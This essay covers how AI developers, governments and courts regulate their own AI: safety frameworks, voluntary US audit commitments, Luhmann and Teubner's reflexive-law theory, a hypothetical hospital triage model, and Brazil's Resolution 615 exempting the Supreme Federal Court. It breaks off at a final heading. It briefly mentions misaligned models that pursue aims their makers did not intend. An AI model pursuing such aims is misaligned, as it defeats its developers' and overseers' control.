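# Limits of institutions regulating the AI they build and use

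## What self-regulation of AI is, and who practises it

An institution regulates itself when it writes, applies or checks the rules for its own conduct. This is widespread in artificial intelligence (AI). Companies decide whether the models they have built are safe enough to sell, and employers, courts and government departments write the rules for how their own staff use AI.

On 1 September 2026, for example, the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots). Anthropic's rules contain two thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. In the report accompanying the release, the model's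 *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached the lower threshold but not the higher. The company put it on general release with the biological safeguards it had used for the previous version. METR, an outside group of AI safety researchers, tested for a different danger, the model's capacity to speed up AI research, and its findings agreed with the company's. Three weeks later, Anthropic released another model, Claude Opus 5.5, which it placed between the same two thresholds in that model's *System Card* (2026).

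Much of the knowledge needed for such a judgement is held by the company that built the model. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Ziosi and twelve co-authors, 2026), points to this expertise in explaining California's law on the most advanced models. The law leaves companies to design their own risk management and gives public bodies the power to verify what the companies claim, which is close to what the legal theorist Gunther Teubner called reflexive law. President Donald Trump made the point more bluntly in September 2026, when he told reporters that the models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to get into them (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). This expertise is a good reason to let a company run the tests, but a weaker reason to let it decide how much risk is acceptable,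 because that depends on what the people who bear the risk would put up with, and the company has no special knowledge of that.

Law is also slow, and AI changes quickly. Ziosi and co-authors describe an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. Duball reports that the US Congress is at an impasse and that House Speaker Mike Johnson regards the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI as already obsolete. The European Union passed a general AI law, but its duties for high-risk systems were delayed. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) attributes the delay largely to the late arrival of the technical standards on which those duties rely. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a survey of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes Microsoft as saying that AI has outrun the frameworks for governing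 it. It also quotes Palantir, a data-analysis company, which told an Australian consultation that there is "copious evidence" that self-regulation will not be enough to restrain the profit motive.

Some institutions would regulate their own AI even if legislatures acted faster, because they have no higher body to set their rules. A lower court can take its rules from a higher court, but the highest court has to write its own or accept rules from another branch of the state, which it may see as a threat to its independence.

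### Developers, adopters and apex bodies

A developer is an organisation that builds an AI system or model. An adopter is an organisation that uses AI in its own work, whether it bought the system or built it. An apex body is an institution with no superior in its own hierarchy, such as a supreme court. An organisation can fit any combination of these terms, because the first two describe what it does with AI and the third describes its position in a hierarchy.

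Anthropic is both a developer and an adopter of AI, since its researchers use its models in their own work. This overlap extends to its safety assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a review by its own model, Claude, of the company's assessment of the danger from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their makers did not intend).

Governments can also oversee AI that they use themselves. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary safety agreement. The same day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the administration launched an AI tool to help the public use government services. Trump said at the launch that nobody could "in theory" hack into it, but offered no evidence. He was speaking for a government that uses AI, and nobody in its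 executive branch ranks above him. Courts and Congress can still constrain him, but they are outside that branch and do not supervise its software from day to day.

The overlaps matter because each one can remove a check. When a bank buys a model from a software company, two organisations with different interests examine it, and the bank can demand test results, refuse delivery or sue. If the bank builds the model itself, there is no such contract and no separate buyer to scrutinise the model. Similarly, a clerk who objects to an AI tool in a district court can complain to a higher court, but a clerk in the supreme court has no higher court to turn to. A supreme court whose own engineers build a tool for sorting appeals is developer, adopter and apex body at once.

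### From a promise to a licence

Institutions regulate their own AI under very different arrangements. Self-certification is an institution's own declaration that it meets a rule, which others accept without outside verification. An outside check is testing, audit, review or sanction by a body that the checked institution does not control. The table lists the arrangements in order, from those that leave the institution the most control to those that leave it the least.

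| Arrangement | How it works |
|---|---|
| Voluntary promise | The institution announces what it will do, and can take the announcement back. |
| Published safety framework | A developer publishes which risks it tests for and what it will do at set thresholds. |
| Self-certification required by law | A law lays down the duty, and the institution declares that it has met it. |
| Audit paid for by the audited | The institution picks an auditor, agrees the terms and pays the bill. |
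| Audit by an appointed outsider | A public authority or another third party picks the auditor and decides what the auditor examines. |
| Licence from a public authority | The institution may not use or sell the system until the authority approves it, and the authority can withdraw approval. |

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* is a typical safety framework. It covers severe risks from the most capable models, and Google sets the thresholds and decides whether any remaining risk is acceptable. Google can also revise the framework. Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI laboratory, announced changes in September 2025 and added a new class of threshold in April 2026. A framework is more specific than a promise, and outsiders can at least compare it with what the company later does. How much it binds the company depends on its wording. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee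 any AI risk mitigation* (2025) concludes that the public cannot reliably depend on the framework of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to prevent harm.

Real arrangements often combine two rows of the table. In the September agreement, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised to work with "independent auditors", who are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The designers' intentions are therefore the standard for the audit. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, report that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and expected the companies to police each other. Duball notes that the parties announced no means of enforcing it. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that in December each company agreed to hire an external auditor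 by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore be hired a month before the standards are in place, and they have no deadline for finishing. The companies pay for their own audits, and because their promise is voluntary, a company could drop its auditor without breaking any law.

Whether a hired auditor counts as an outside check depends on how much control the client keeps, for instance over what the auditor sees and whether the findings are made public. The same is true of outside testers invited by a developer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on independent external testing, but the report is Google's own.

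Public bodies need the same scrutiny. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a division of the US Commerce Department that works on AI safety, is meant to be independent. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office. The centre is still outside the AI companies, but it would be hard to call it an outside check on the White House's own use of AI.

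An industry body would fall somewhere between a hired auditor and an appointed one. No single company would control it, though the companies together might. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a common body to test advanced models before deployment. The talks followed a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers.

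Some kinds of checking do not work without an outsider. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates techniques for governing AI models while they run, under four scenarios. The weakest is self-regulation, in which companies set the standards and only reputation, contracts and pressure from one another enforce them. Of its twenty ratings, twelve are "supporting" and four "irrelevant", and in three cases self-regulation blocks the technique. Those three techniques depend on attestation, a formal assurance about a system, which means little unless a trusted third party backs it. Self-regulation has the advantage for only one technique, monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

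The table is ordered by control, not by safety. A company's own framework can be more demanding than the checks of an authority that grants licences without reading the applications.

### Four questions to put to every case

Labels such as "voluntary" or "audited" don't describe much of how an arrangement works. It is more useful to ask who writes the rules, who checks compliance, who can change or waive the rules, and who can impose consequences.

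*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) harshly criticises the voluntary commitments of AI companies. The companies define safety, evaluate themselves against that definition and interpret the results, and they need not justify their decisions before any forum. The paper also acknowledges that several of them have delayed or restricted releases because of their own tests. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's chief executive announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Such a pause is a real consequence, though the company that imposes it can also lift it.

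At a hypothetical hospital, the data team has built a triage model for the emergency department. A nurse enters each patient's symptoms, pulse and blood pressure, and the model assigns a level of urgency. The hospital is both developer and adopter, and no outside authority has examined the model.

A committee of the hospital's doctors and managers sets a rule that the model may rate as non-urgent no more than 2% of the patients who turn out to need intensive care within a day. The committee has also chosen which mistake to count, and it has set no limit on false alarms or on errors among patients who speak the local language badly.

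The data team checks the model against last year's records, which cover 1,000 patients who needed intensive care. Of these, 250 arrived at night, when staff take less detailed notes, and the team excludes them because their data are poor. The model missed 12 of the other 750, or 1.6%, and it passes. Had the team included the night patients, it would have found 15 more misses, for a total of 27 in 1,000, or 2.7%, and the model would have failed. Nobody has lied, and the reason for the exclusion is respectable. An outsider might have insisted on the full count, but might also never have learned that the night notes lacked detail, which the data team knew from the start.

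In January the department fills up, and the medical director uses an emergency clause to raise the limit to 3% until spring. The model would now pass even on the full count, although nobody has improved it. The waiver may be sensible, since a long queue without the model could be more dangerous than a short one with it. The answer to the third question depends on whether anyone else has to agree to the waiver, whether the hospital publishes it, and whether it ends in spring as planned.

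In February a patient whom the model rated non-urgent dies in the waiting room. The medical director, who signed the waiver and also answers for waiting times, is the person who can switch the model off. The family can sue, and a court is an outside check, but it acts only after the harm and only if the family finds out that a model made the rating.

Other arrangements would change some or all of these answers. If a law set the 2% limit and required the hospital to certify compliance, the legislature would write the rule, but the data team would still decide whether to count the night patients. A hired auditor could recount if the contract gave access to the night records. An auditor appointed by the health ministry would not depend on the contract for access, but the hospital could ignore the findings unless a law attached a penalty to them. Under a licence, the ministry could set the limit,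 inspect the count, decide on waivers and take the model out of use, which would leave none of the four to the hospital, though a ministry that also owned and ran the hospital would be licensing its own model.

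## What systems theory says about institutions that regulate themselves

The meaning of a rule often changes once an institution applies it. In the hospital example, the meaning of the 2% limit came to depend on which records the data team chose. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998) developed a general theory that explains why this happens. Gunther Teubner, the legal theorist behind the idea of reflexive law, adopted most of that theory and tried to draw practical advice from it. Neither developed the theory with AI in mind. Their examples are welfare offices, trade unions and multinational companies, and the theory has serious critics even for those cases.

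### Law, the economy and politics as separate systems

The basic units in Luhmann's theory are communications, not people. Judgments, payments and campaign speeches are all communications, and each connects mostly to others of its own kind. Judges cite earlier judgments, and sellers set prices by looking at other prices. Luhmann called a self-sustaining chain of such communications a social system. The chain needs people, but Golia and Teubner (2021) explain in *Societal Constitutionalism* that the theory counts them as part of the system's surroundings. The same person can argue a case, buy shares and vote, while law, the economy and politics remain separate systems.

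Each system has a two-valued code for sorting events. In law the question is whether something is legal or illegal, in the economy whether it pays, and in politics whether it wins or loses power. The result under one code does not determine the result under another. An illegal deal can make money, and a court does not acquit a company for being profitable. A code cannot settle a case by itself, so lawyers need statutes, doctrines and rules of evidence to decide whether an act is legal. Luhmann called these rules programmes. *Engineered Autopoiesis* (Markou, 2026), a paper on the automation of law, stresses that lawyers keep rewriting the programmes as they apply them, while the code stays the same.

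Luhmann's central claim is that these systems are closed. *Autopoiesis in Law and Society* (Teubner, 1984) describes law as circular, because a decision is valid if it follows a rule, and the rule is valid because court decisions put it into effect. A minister's promise has no legal force until parliament turns it into a statute, and a laboratory finding can't support a conviction until a court admits it as evidence. Luhmann calls this autopoiesis ("self-making"), a term from biology that Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela used to describe living things. A cell takes in food from outside but makes its own parts. Lawyers likewise take in facts from outside the law, but only a legal act can produce more law.

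Legal rules also stay in force when people break them. When someone steals, the court keeps the rule against theft and punishes the thief, whereas forecasters change a forecast that proves wrong. Luhmann called an expectation normative if people keep it when events contradict it, and cognitive if they revise it.

The distinction is useful for safety frameworks, although Luhmann never applied it to them. Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that scores above a threshold on a test of dangerous abilities, and its next model exceeds it. If the developer holds the model back, it has treated the threshold as a norm. If it decides the threshold was too cautious and raises it, it has treated the threshold as a forecast, whatever the framework calls it. Raising it may be right, since early thresholds are partly guesswork, but a threshold does not restrain a developer that raises it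 whenever a model exceeds it.

Closed systems still affect one another through lasting links, which Luhmann called structural couplings. One example is a contract, which a lawyer sees as valid or void and a trader sees as a deal that brings a gain or a loss. When a legislature changes what makes a contract valid, traders recalculate and make different deals, though nobody has told them which deals to make. A constitution similarly links law and politics, giving each a foundation it cannot supply for itself. Politicians appeal to the constitution as the legal basis of their power, while lawyers trace the validity of the whole legal order back to the political act that created it.

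An outside rule therefore reaches an institution only as a disturbance, or "irritation", which prompts a change without determining what the change will be. Suppose a government promises safer emergency departments after several deaths. Legal drafters turn the promise into a duty to keep missed emergencies below 2%, and must define a missed emergency. The hospital's finance office compares the price of a better model with the likely fine. The data team is given the target and has to decide which records count towards it. Each group has responded sensibly to what it was given, but the original aim of fewer deaths in waiting rooms may have been lost.

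A hospital or an AI company is an organisation in which several systems, such as law and the economy, operate. Luhmann treated organisations as a separate type of system, made of decisions. Claims about the economy as a whole may not apply to a single firm, because its chief executive can order the staff to follow a rule.

### Reflexive law and the regulatory trilemma

If rules only disturb institutions, legislatures need another way to get results. Teubner (1983), in *Substantive and Reflexive Elements in Modern Law*, suggested that legislatures should regulate how institutions make decisions and leave the decisions to them. He contrasted this reflexive law with two older styles. Formal law lays down general rules within which people pursue their own ends. Substantive law, the main instrument of the welfare state, aims at particular results.

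His example is a dispute over a contract. A judge applying formal law asks only whether general conditions hold, such as whether the parties really agreed. Under substantive law, a legislature or court sets or alters the terms. Reflexive law is meant to equalise the parties' bargaining power and make them consider the effects on others, but it leaves the terms to them.

The same contrast applies to the triage model, though this application is not Teubner's. Formal law would enforce the hospital's contracts with its suppliers and patients. Substantive law would set the 2% limit. Reflexive law would let the hospital's committee set the limit, but would give patients' representatives seats on the committee and require it to publish the full count and answer objections.

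Teubner's proposal differs from deregulation because he wanted the law to redistribute rights and powers within the fields it covers. Collective bargaining is his best example, because labour law shapes who may negotiate and how, but mostly leaves the outcome to unions and employers. In companies, he hoped internal structures would replace detailed outside control by forcing managers to deal with outside conflicts in their own decisions.

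Teubner wrote that his whole argument was a hypothesis and would have to survive strong empirical testing. He also called consumer protection a "shaky example", because the strategy fails where one side can keep its advantage in power and information. This exception covers much of AI, where developers hold most of the knowledge about their models. By Teubner's own test, a law that only organises the developer's self-regulation will fail unless it also moves information out of the company.

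The case for indirect methods rests largely on the failures of direct ones. Teubner described a "regulatory trilemma" in a 1985 essay. As Golia and Teubner restate it, when the state intervenes directly in a field with its own logic, the law tends to be ineffective, damage the field, or fall under the field's influence. Invented examples from the hospital can illustrate all three failures.

A law may have no effect on the work it is supposed to change. For example, a statute might require the hospital to explain each urgency rating to the patient. The hospital could respond by printing a leaflet that describes the model in general terms and having the receptionist hand it out, while triage continues as before.

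A law may also affect an institution so strongly that it stops the institution from doing its work. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, from whom Teubner took part of his argument, worried that legal regulation was "colonising" schools and families and destroying what made them work. Suppose a statute requires a doctor to review and sign every rating the model gives. If 15 patients arrive each hour at night and each review takes four minutes, the only doctor on duty spends the whole hour reviewing and has no time to treat anyone, so obeying the statute leaves patients worse off.

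The third failure is capture. The health ministry employs nobody who can design a test for triage models, so it adopts the one that a hospital's engineers already use. That test, which suits the hospital but leaves out patients with poor records, becomes the legal definition of safety. The September agreement between AI companies and the US government comes close to this because its audits use the designers' own intentions as the standard.

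The trilemma describes a tendency, and direct rules sometimes work. Governments got lead out of petrol by banning it, but they knew what they wanted to remove and could measure it. The trilemma is a bigger problem when lawmakers cannot yet define the result they want, as is usually the case with advanced AI.

### When a company's code becomes a constitution

In *Self-Constitutionalizing TNCs?*, Teubner (2011) later examined the codes of conduct that transnational corporations (TNCs) adopt on labour, the environment and human rights, often after a scandal. AI developers' safety frameworks are the same general type of document.

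He found the usual order of law reversed, with states producing soft law and companies hard law. A United Nations draft of 2003 would have put companies under binding norms and a supranational regulator, but influential states and company lobbies resisted, and only recommendations survived. Companies' own codes, by contrast, bind their employees and, through contracts, their suppliers, and compliance departments punish breaches.

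Teubner argues that such a code can amount to a constitution, but only if it contains more than rules of conduct. He relies on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between primary rules, which govern conduct, and secondary rules, which set out how to identify, interpret and change the primary rules, and who may do so. In a developer's framework, "test every new model for help with biological weapons" would be a primary rule, and "the board may change the thresholds after consulting the safety committee" would be a secondary one. Company codes typically have general principles at the top, monitoring and enforcement in the middle and concrete instructions at the bottom, with the secondary rules in the upper two levels.

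Teubner requires "double reflexivity" in addition to secondary rules. This is a lasting link between two processes of self-examination. In the legal process, the company has rules about its rules. In the organisational process, it examines its basic principles and its relations with its employees, the public and the natural environment. The code becomes a constitution when it links the two, so that the company's conclusions about its responsibilities govern how it makes and reviews its rules. Managers then ask whether every decision is compatible with the code, as well as whether it is legal and profitable. At an AI developer, the sign of such a constitution would be that the company's own code stopped a lawful and profitable release.

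Many codes never get that far, and Teubner accepts that companies often write them for public relations or to head off legislation. He attributes the codes that do get there to outside pressure, which he calls indispensable, and rules out corporate ethics as the motive. Most of the pressure comes from protest movements, unions, consumers and investors, and less of it comes from states than one might expect.

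Companies use public codes to gauge what society expects of them. Experts turn the codes into models and monitoring schemes, negotiators bargain over them, and the company then writes its own rules rather than adopting the outsiders' rules word for word. Teubner cites empirical studies in which codes did improve working conditions and environmental protection. Permanent monitoring by non-governmental organisations, or a binding contract with an independent certifier, was probably among the most important conditions for success.

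The claim that companies never restrain themselves out of conviction is hard to test. Some founders and employees believe in the limits they propose. Teubner could reply that they were anticipating pressure, but he gives no way to distinguish that from belief.

Golia and Teubner turn the observation into advice for lawmakers. They argue that the state should neither dictate results nor withdraw. Instead, state law and civil society should together put such massive pressure on a field that it has to build effective limits of its own. They do not define "massive", so the advice fits any outcome. If a company fails to adopt serious limits, one can always say that the pressure was not massive enough. Testing the advice would require an independent measure of pressure, such as the size of fines or the number of customers lost.

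A case they cite gives an example of such pressure. In 2021 a district court in The Hague ordered the oil company Shell to use its corporate policy to cut its group's carbon dioxide emissions by a net 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. The court based the order on a general duty of care in Dutch law, which it interpreted using human rights treaties and non-binding UN principles for business. An appeal court overturned the order in 2024. The case still complicates Teubner's 2011 account, in which public codes can only serve as appeals from outside, because a ruling that stood for three years gave some of them legal weight.

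### Can law steer anything?

Reflexive law met immediate resistance. In *The Poverty of Evolutionism*, Blankenburg (1984) denied that law was evolving from formal through substantive to reflexive types. He saw legal history as more like a cycle, and argued that all three elements had long existed side by side. For example, the General Law that Frederick the Great commissioned for Prussia in 1780 already left much regulation to guilds and landowners. Blankenburg also argued that procedural rules do not replace detailed ones. Once a law creates committees and supervisors, they write their own rules to fill the gaps, people challenge those rules in court, and those being regulated look for ways around all the rules.

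Blankenburg's treatment of Teubner's examples is more damaging. Workers, rather than labour law, created collective bargaining by forcing employers to negotiate through strikes and boycotts, often illegally. Consumer bodies get results through publicity rather than legal powers. Companies under pressure can set up advisory boards, but a board may only absorb the protest. Blankenburg wrote that what a board achieves depends on how its members are recruited and what powers they have, and the same two questions apply to an AI company's safety committee.

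In his rejoinder, Teubner rejected the idea that law must develop through necessary stages, and he agreed that legal regulation would keep growing. He claimed that its quality could change if lawmakers took account of the closure of the fields they regulate. He compared such fields to black boxes. A regulator sees what goes into a company and what comes out but not how one turns into the other, and the company sees the regulator in the same way. Through repeated dealings, each can learn to predict the other without seeing inside it. The comparison fits AI especially well because the developer cannot fully see into its own model either. But Teubner mostly restates his theory more abstractly, and he does not answer Blankenburg's evidence about unions and advisory boards.

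Luhmann (1985) attacked from the opposite direction, pointing out in *Einige Probleme mit „reflexivem Recht“* ("Some problems with 'reflexive law'") that law is a closed system as well. If closed systems can regulate only themselves, it is unclear how law could regulate the economy even indirectly, and he considered the problem theoretically unsolved. He continued to doubt into the 1990s that law could steer society. He also feared that a court that keeps adjusting its rules to their likely effects may stop providing the stable expectations that people need from it.

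Teubner answered that law can still disturb other systems in ways that make some outcomes more likely, although it cannot guarantee any. The two men disagreed less than it seems, since both denied that a legislature can command a social result. They differed over whether such uncertain influence counts as regulation. Teubner's modest claim is enough for anyone drafting an AI law, because a law can be useful without guaranteeing its result, as speed limits are.

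Markou applies the theory to a question neither of them faced: what happens when software takes over part of law's own work. He criticizes *The Legal Singularity*, a 2023 book in which Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie look forward to a legal order where computation gives practically every legal question an immediate and just answer. Markou replies that such an order would keep the vocabulary of law but replace the process in which people argue, appeal and revise doctrine over time. He calls the result "engineered autopoiesis".

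Discretion would move to the choice of training data, the features the software considers, the thresholds and the handling of exceptions. The hospital made a small choice of this kind when it dropped the night patients, which had the effect of a rule though the committee never voted on it. Markou also defends some of law's slowness, because it gives people time to contest a decision before it becomes final.

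Ordinary courts can still review some of these hidden choices. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped the government's use of SyRI, a system that scored people for the risk of welfare fraud, but the plaintiffs could sue only because they knew the system existed.

### Four expectations for AI

Four expectations about institutions and their AI can be inferred from these texts, some with more confidence than others, though none of the texts lists such predictions itself.

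An institution will rework outside rules in its own terms. This follows fairly directly from closure and from Teubner's account of how companies translate public codes. The institution will probably give words such as "risk", "bias" and "independent" working definitions that fit what it already measures.

Teubner argues at length that institutions limit themselves only under outside pressure. One can infer from this that the limits should loosen when the pressure eases. But a company that had truly built a constitution for itself might keep its limits for some time out of habit, or because its staff had come to believe in them.

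The body at the top of a hierarchy will exempt itself from checks. Luhmann argues that law cannot rest each rule on a higher rule forever, and a chain of checkers has the same problem, since each checker needs a checker of its own. The top body can end the chain by writing rules for everyone below it and leaving itself out. This is the loosest of the four inferences, because the theory implies that the chain must end but not that it must end in an exemption. Two bodies of equal rank could check each other, much as law and politics support each other through a constitution.

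Outside checkers will have blind spots too. Luhmann's objection to Teubner applies to regulators and auditors as much as to legislatures. In Teubner's terms, they deal with their own internal model of the institution, not the institution itself. An auditor finds only what the audit method can detect, and a court considers only the disputes that somebody brings to it. A second checker with a different method would help, but it would have its own blind spots.

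### The economic explanation

An economist could explain much of this through incentives and hidden information, without systems theory. In the simplest model, an institution obeys a rule if obeying costs less than the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. Suppose the hospital needs better night records to count its errors properly, and these would cost €300,000 a year. If the fine for an incomplete count is €2 million and the ministry has a 10% chance of noticing, the expected penalty is €200,000, so it is cheaper to leave the count as it is. If the chance of detection rises to 20%, the expected penalty is €400,000 and the hospital improves its records. If the ministry later cuts its inspections, the hospital has reason to return to incomplete counts.

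The chance of detection is often low because of hidden information. For example, the hospital knows that its night notes are poor, but the ministry does not. Some of the evidence in the legal debate fits this model without Luhmann's theory. Blankenburg observes that producers fear consumer groups' lawsuits because of the bad publicity rather than because they expect to lose, and that the threat of a lawsuit helps to enforce labour law in larger German firms. The consumers and investors in Teubner's account of company codes also apply incentives.

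The table sets the economic explanation of each expectation beside the evidence that would tell against the expectation itself.

| Expectation | Economic explanation | Evidence against the expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions rework outside rules | They choose the cheapest reading that they can defend | An institution adopts the lawmakers' meaning and changes the practice they wanted to change |
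| Limits follow pressure and loosen when it eases | The expected penalty rises and falls | A costly limit appears without pressure, or outlasts it by years |
| An exemption protects the top | Powerful bodies avoid scrutiny when they can | An apex body submits its own AI to a check that it does not control |
| Checkers have blind spots | They know less than the checked, and may depend on them for fees | Checkers regularly find kinds of failure that their methods were not built to find |

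Systems theory adds a reason to expect distortion even when nobody profits from it. Even if a hospital wants to comply, has the money and hides nothing, its data team must still turn "missed emergency" into a database entry, and something may get lost. Such a loss also calls for a different remedy. A fine ten times larger would make the hospital work harder on the number it reports, but if that number leaves out night patients, the model will improve only for day patients. To improve results at night, somebody would have to reopen the definition, and reflexive law is supposed to create procedures for doing that.

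Economists make a similar point when they observe that people who work towards a measured target neglect what it leaves out, and that measuring everything is expensive. The advantage of systems theory is therefore its emphasis on how an institution defines compliance, which is taken as given in a simple calculation of fines.

The theory's claim that institutions are closed is close to a definition, so no observation could refute it. If a law changes a company's behaviour, a follower of Luhmann can call the law a successful irritation, and if it fails, they can say the company was closed to it. Teubner himself said in 1984 that he was using the theory only as a "strictly heuristic device", a way of finding hypotheses, and that is a fair description of its worth.

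The four expectations could prove false, but confirming them would not always favour systems theory over economics. Both would predict, for example, that a company will drop an expensive promise once the public has lost interest. The cases that can distinguish them are those in which an institution gains from compliance and outsiders can see everything it does. Incentives and information are enough to explain the result if the institution applies the rule as the lawmakers meant it, but not if the rule's meaning still shifts. Such cases will be rare in AI, where the institutions that know most about a system usually also have the most to gain from a lenient reading of the rules.

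## Brazil's courts: AI rules for every court except the highest

At the end of 2024, Brazil's courts had more than 80 million cases pending, and the average case took four years. *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário* (Barroso and Mello, 2025) cites these figures to explain why the courts turned to AI. From September 2023 to September 2025, Luís Roberto Barroso presided over both the Supreme Federal Court (STF), Brazil's highest court, and the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration, finances and discipline of 91 other courts (STF and CNJ, *Prestação de contas da gestão*, 2025). In March 2025 the CNJ issued Resolution 615, which sets AI rules for the judiciary but does not bind the STF. The STF had launched its own generative AI tool three months earlier.

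### How Resolution 615 works

Under Article 9 of the CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), the court that built or bought a system is the first to rate it as high or low risk, using lists in an annex and criteria set by a national AI committee. The court should preferably do this while testing the system, but it may rate a low-risk system as late as the day the system goes into use. This timing is circular, because a court has to assume that a system is low-risk before it can delay the rating.

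For a high-risk system, the court must document the design in plain language, assess the effects on fundamental rights, publish the conclusions and arrange regular audits. A low-risk system needs only periodic review and a basic entry on Sinapses, the CNJ's platform for cataloguing and auditing the courts' AI.

The committee can change the rating a court gives its own system, on its own initiative or in response to a reasoned request, and can order an assessment of the system's effects. But it must respect the courts' autonomy as far as possible, and it will know most systems only through what the courts have registered. The Portuguese text requires the committee to set the rating criteria, whereas an English version, the National Council of Justice's *Resolution No. 615/2025, of March 11, 2025* (2025), uses "may".

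Article 15 gives the committee 14 full members. Going by the categories it lists, ten come from the CNJ, the courts, the judges' training schools and the judges' associations, and can vote. The other four represent the bar, public prosecutors, public defenders and civil society, and may speak but not vote. The president of the CNJ appoints the members, and the CNJ's plenary can reverse the committee's decisions. The outsiders are weak by Blankenburg's two tests for advisory boards, recruitment and powers. They do have some rights apart from their seats. If there are signs that a system has violated fundamental rights, the bar and the prosecutors can read the impact assessment and petition the committee to consider an audit.

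Under Article 39, each court must publish an account of its AI systems that covers their costs, performance and risk of errors. An external auditor reviews that account only if the court or the committee orders it. Article 16 requires the committee to have all systems audited before use and periodically afterwards, "whenever possible", but does not require auditors from outside the judiciary.

The committee also monitors breaches, but under Article 40 this monitoring is not disciplinary. The committee can set a deadline for correcting a fault and can report it to a body with the power to act. Since the CNJ has disciplinary power over judges, a breach could still lead to a sanction, though the AI committee would not impose it. There is a good reason to separate monitoring from punishment. Aviation authorities do the same with some incident reporting, because pilots who fear a penalty report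 fewer mistakes.

Courts must tell the committee about incidents that harm a system's operation, data security or the service to the public. Article 42 gives them 72 hours after identifying the incident. The deadline therefore never begins for an error that nobody notices, such as an AI summary that leaves out an appellant's best argument.

Under Article 19, a judge who uses a language model to help draft a ruling decides whether the ruling mentions it. The court's internal system must log the use automatically, for statistics, monitoring and a possible audit. If a ruling denying someone a pension doesn't mention a model, the claimant may suspect that one misread the file but cannot tell from the ruling whether one was used.

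The log may also miss some uses. Where a court offers no tool, judges and staff may take out private subscriptions, provided they tell the court. Barroso and Mello summarise a CNJ-commissioned study that found staff were unsure whether such tools were lawful and often hid their use from colleagues and superiors. The resolution removes that doubt, so more staff may now disclose their use, but the court still depends on them to do so.

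### Why the Supreme Federal Court is outside

The resolution's text does not exclude the STF. Article 1 applies the rules to the "Judiciary", and Brazil's constitution lists the STF first among the judiciary's bodies. Lawyers nevertheless agree that the court is exempt. Tamer (2025), in *Regulação da inteligência artificial no Judiciário brasileiro*, places it outside the CNJ's regulatory scope. Canalli (2026), a former head of the STF's AI office, says the same in *Entrevista com o Professor Rodrigo Canalli sobre Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário*, but adds that the resolution has great persuasive force at the court.

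The exemption comes from limits that the STF itself set on the CNJ's powers. A constitutional amendment created the CNJ in 2004 and gave it control over the judiciary's administration and finances, again without an express exception for the highest court. An association of judges challenged the amendment in a case called ADI 3367. In 2005 the STF upheld the council but ruled that its authority covers only the courts and judges below the STF. The court reasoned that the council must be subordinate to it because the constitution makes the STF the judge of cases against the council.

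The STF thus ruled in its own favour, but it did so twenty years before Resolution 615, in a dispute about whether the council could exist at all. Its exemption from the AI rules follows from that earlier decision and was not written for AI.

The constitution makes the president of the STF president of the CNJ as well, so the same person appoints the committee that supervises other courts' AI and runs the one court that the committee cannot supervise. In September 2024, according to Barroso and Mello, an STF panel also ruled on a case that arose from a CNJ proceeding about AI. The panel accepted that courts may use the technology, provided that judges and staff answer personally for decisions made in their name. The CNJ cites the same proceeding in the preamble to Resolution 615.

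The STF has two policies of its own that bear on AI, but neither was written for generative AI. Its privacy and personal data policy, set out in *Resolução 759, de 17 de dezembro de 2021* (2021), is older than ChatGPT. Its general governance policy draws on a guide by the Federal Court of Accounts, which audits federal spending. Barroso and Mello add that the court has adopted standards similar to the CNJ's and that people supervise all its AI tools. In 2026 Barroso's successor, Edson Fachin, said that AI in law must be subordinate to the protection of the human person, as reported in Correio do Povo's *Fachin afirma que uso de IA no Direito*. Applying that principle to a particular tool would require a more specific rule.

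The court's most concrete restraint was Barroso's decision, as president, not to release the function of its drafting tool, MARIA, that proposes whole decisions. He considered the matter too immature, partly because there was no rigorous code of ethics for it, though he expects such use to become inevitable. Nobody outside the court had forced him to do this, so his decision counts against the view that institutions limit themselves only under pressure. But the STF still had no adequate written rules for its most sensitive use of AI, and a later president could release the function without asking the CNJ.

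| Question | Courts under the CNJ | STF |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | The CNJ | The STF |
| Who checks compliance? | The court itself, then the CNJ's AI committee | The STF's own staff |
| Who can change or waive the rules? | The CNJ's plenary; the committee can change a system's risk rating | The STF, and in practice often its president |
| Who can impose a consequence? | The court can withdraw a system, and disciplinary bodies can act against judges | The STF; the Senate can remove a justice, but only for grave offences |

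### Where MARIA would fall

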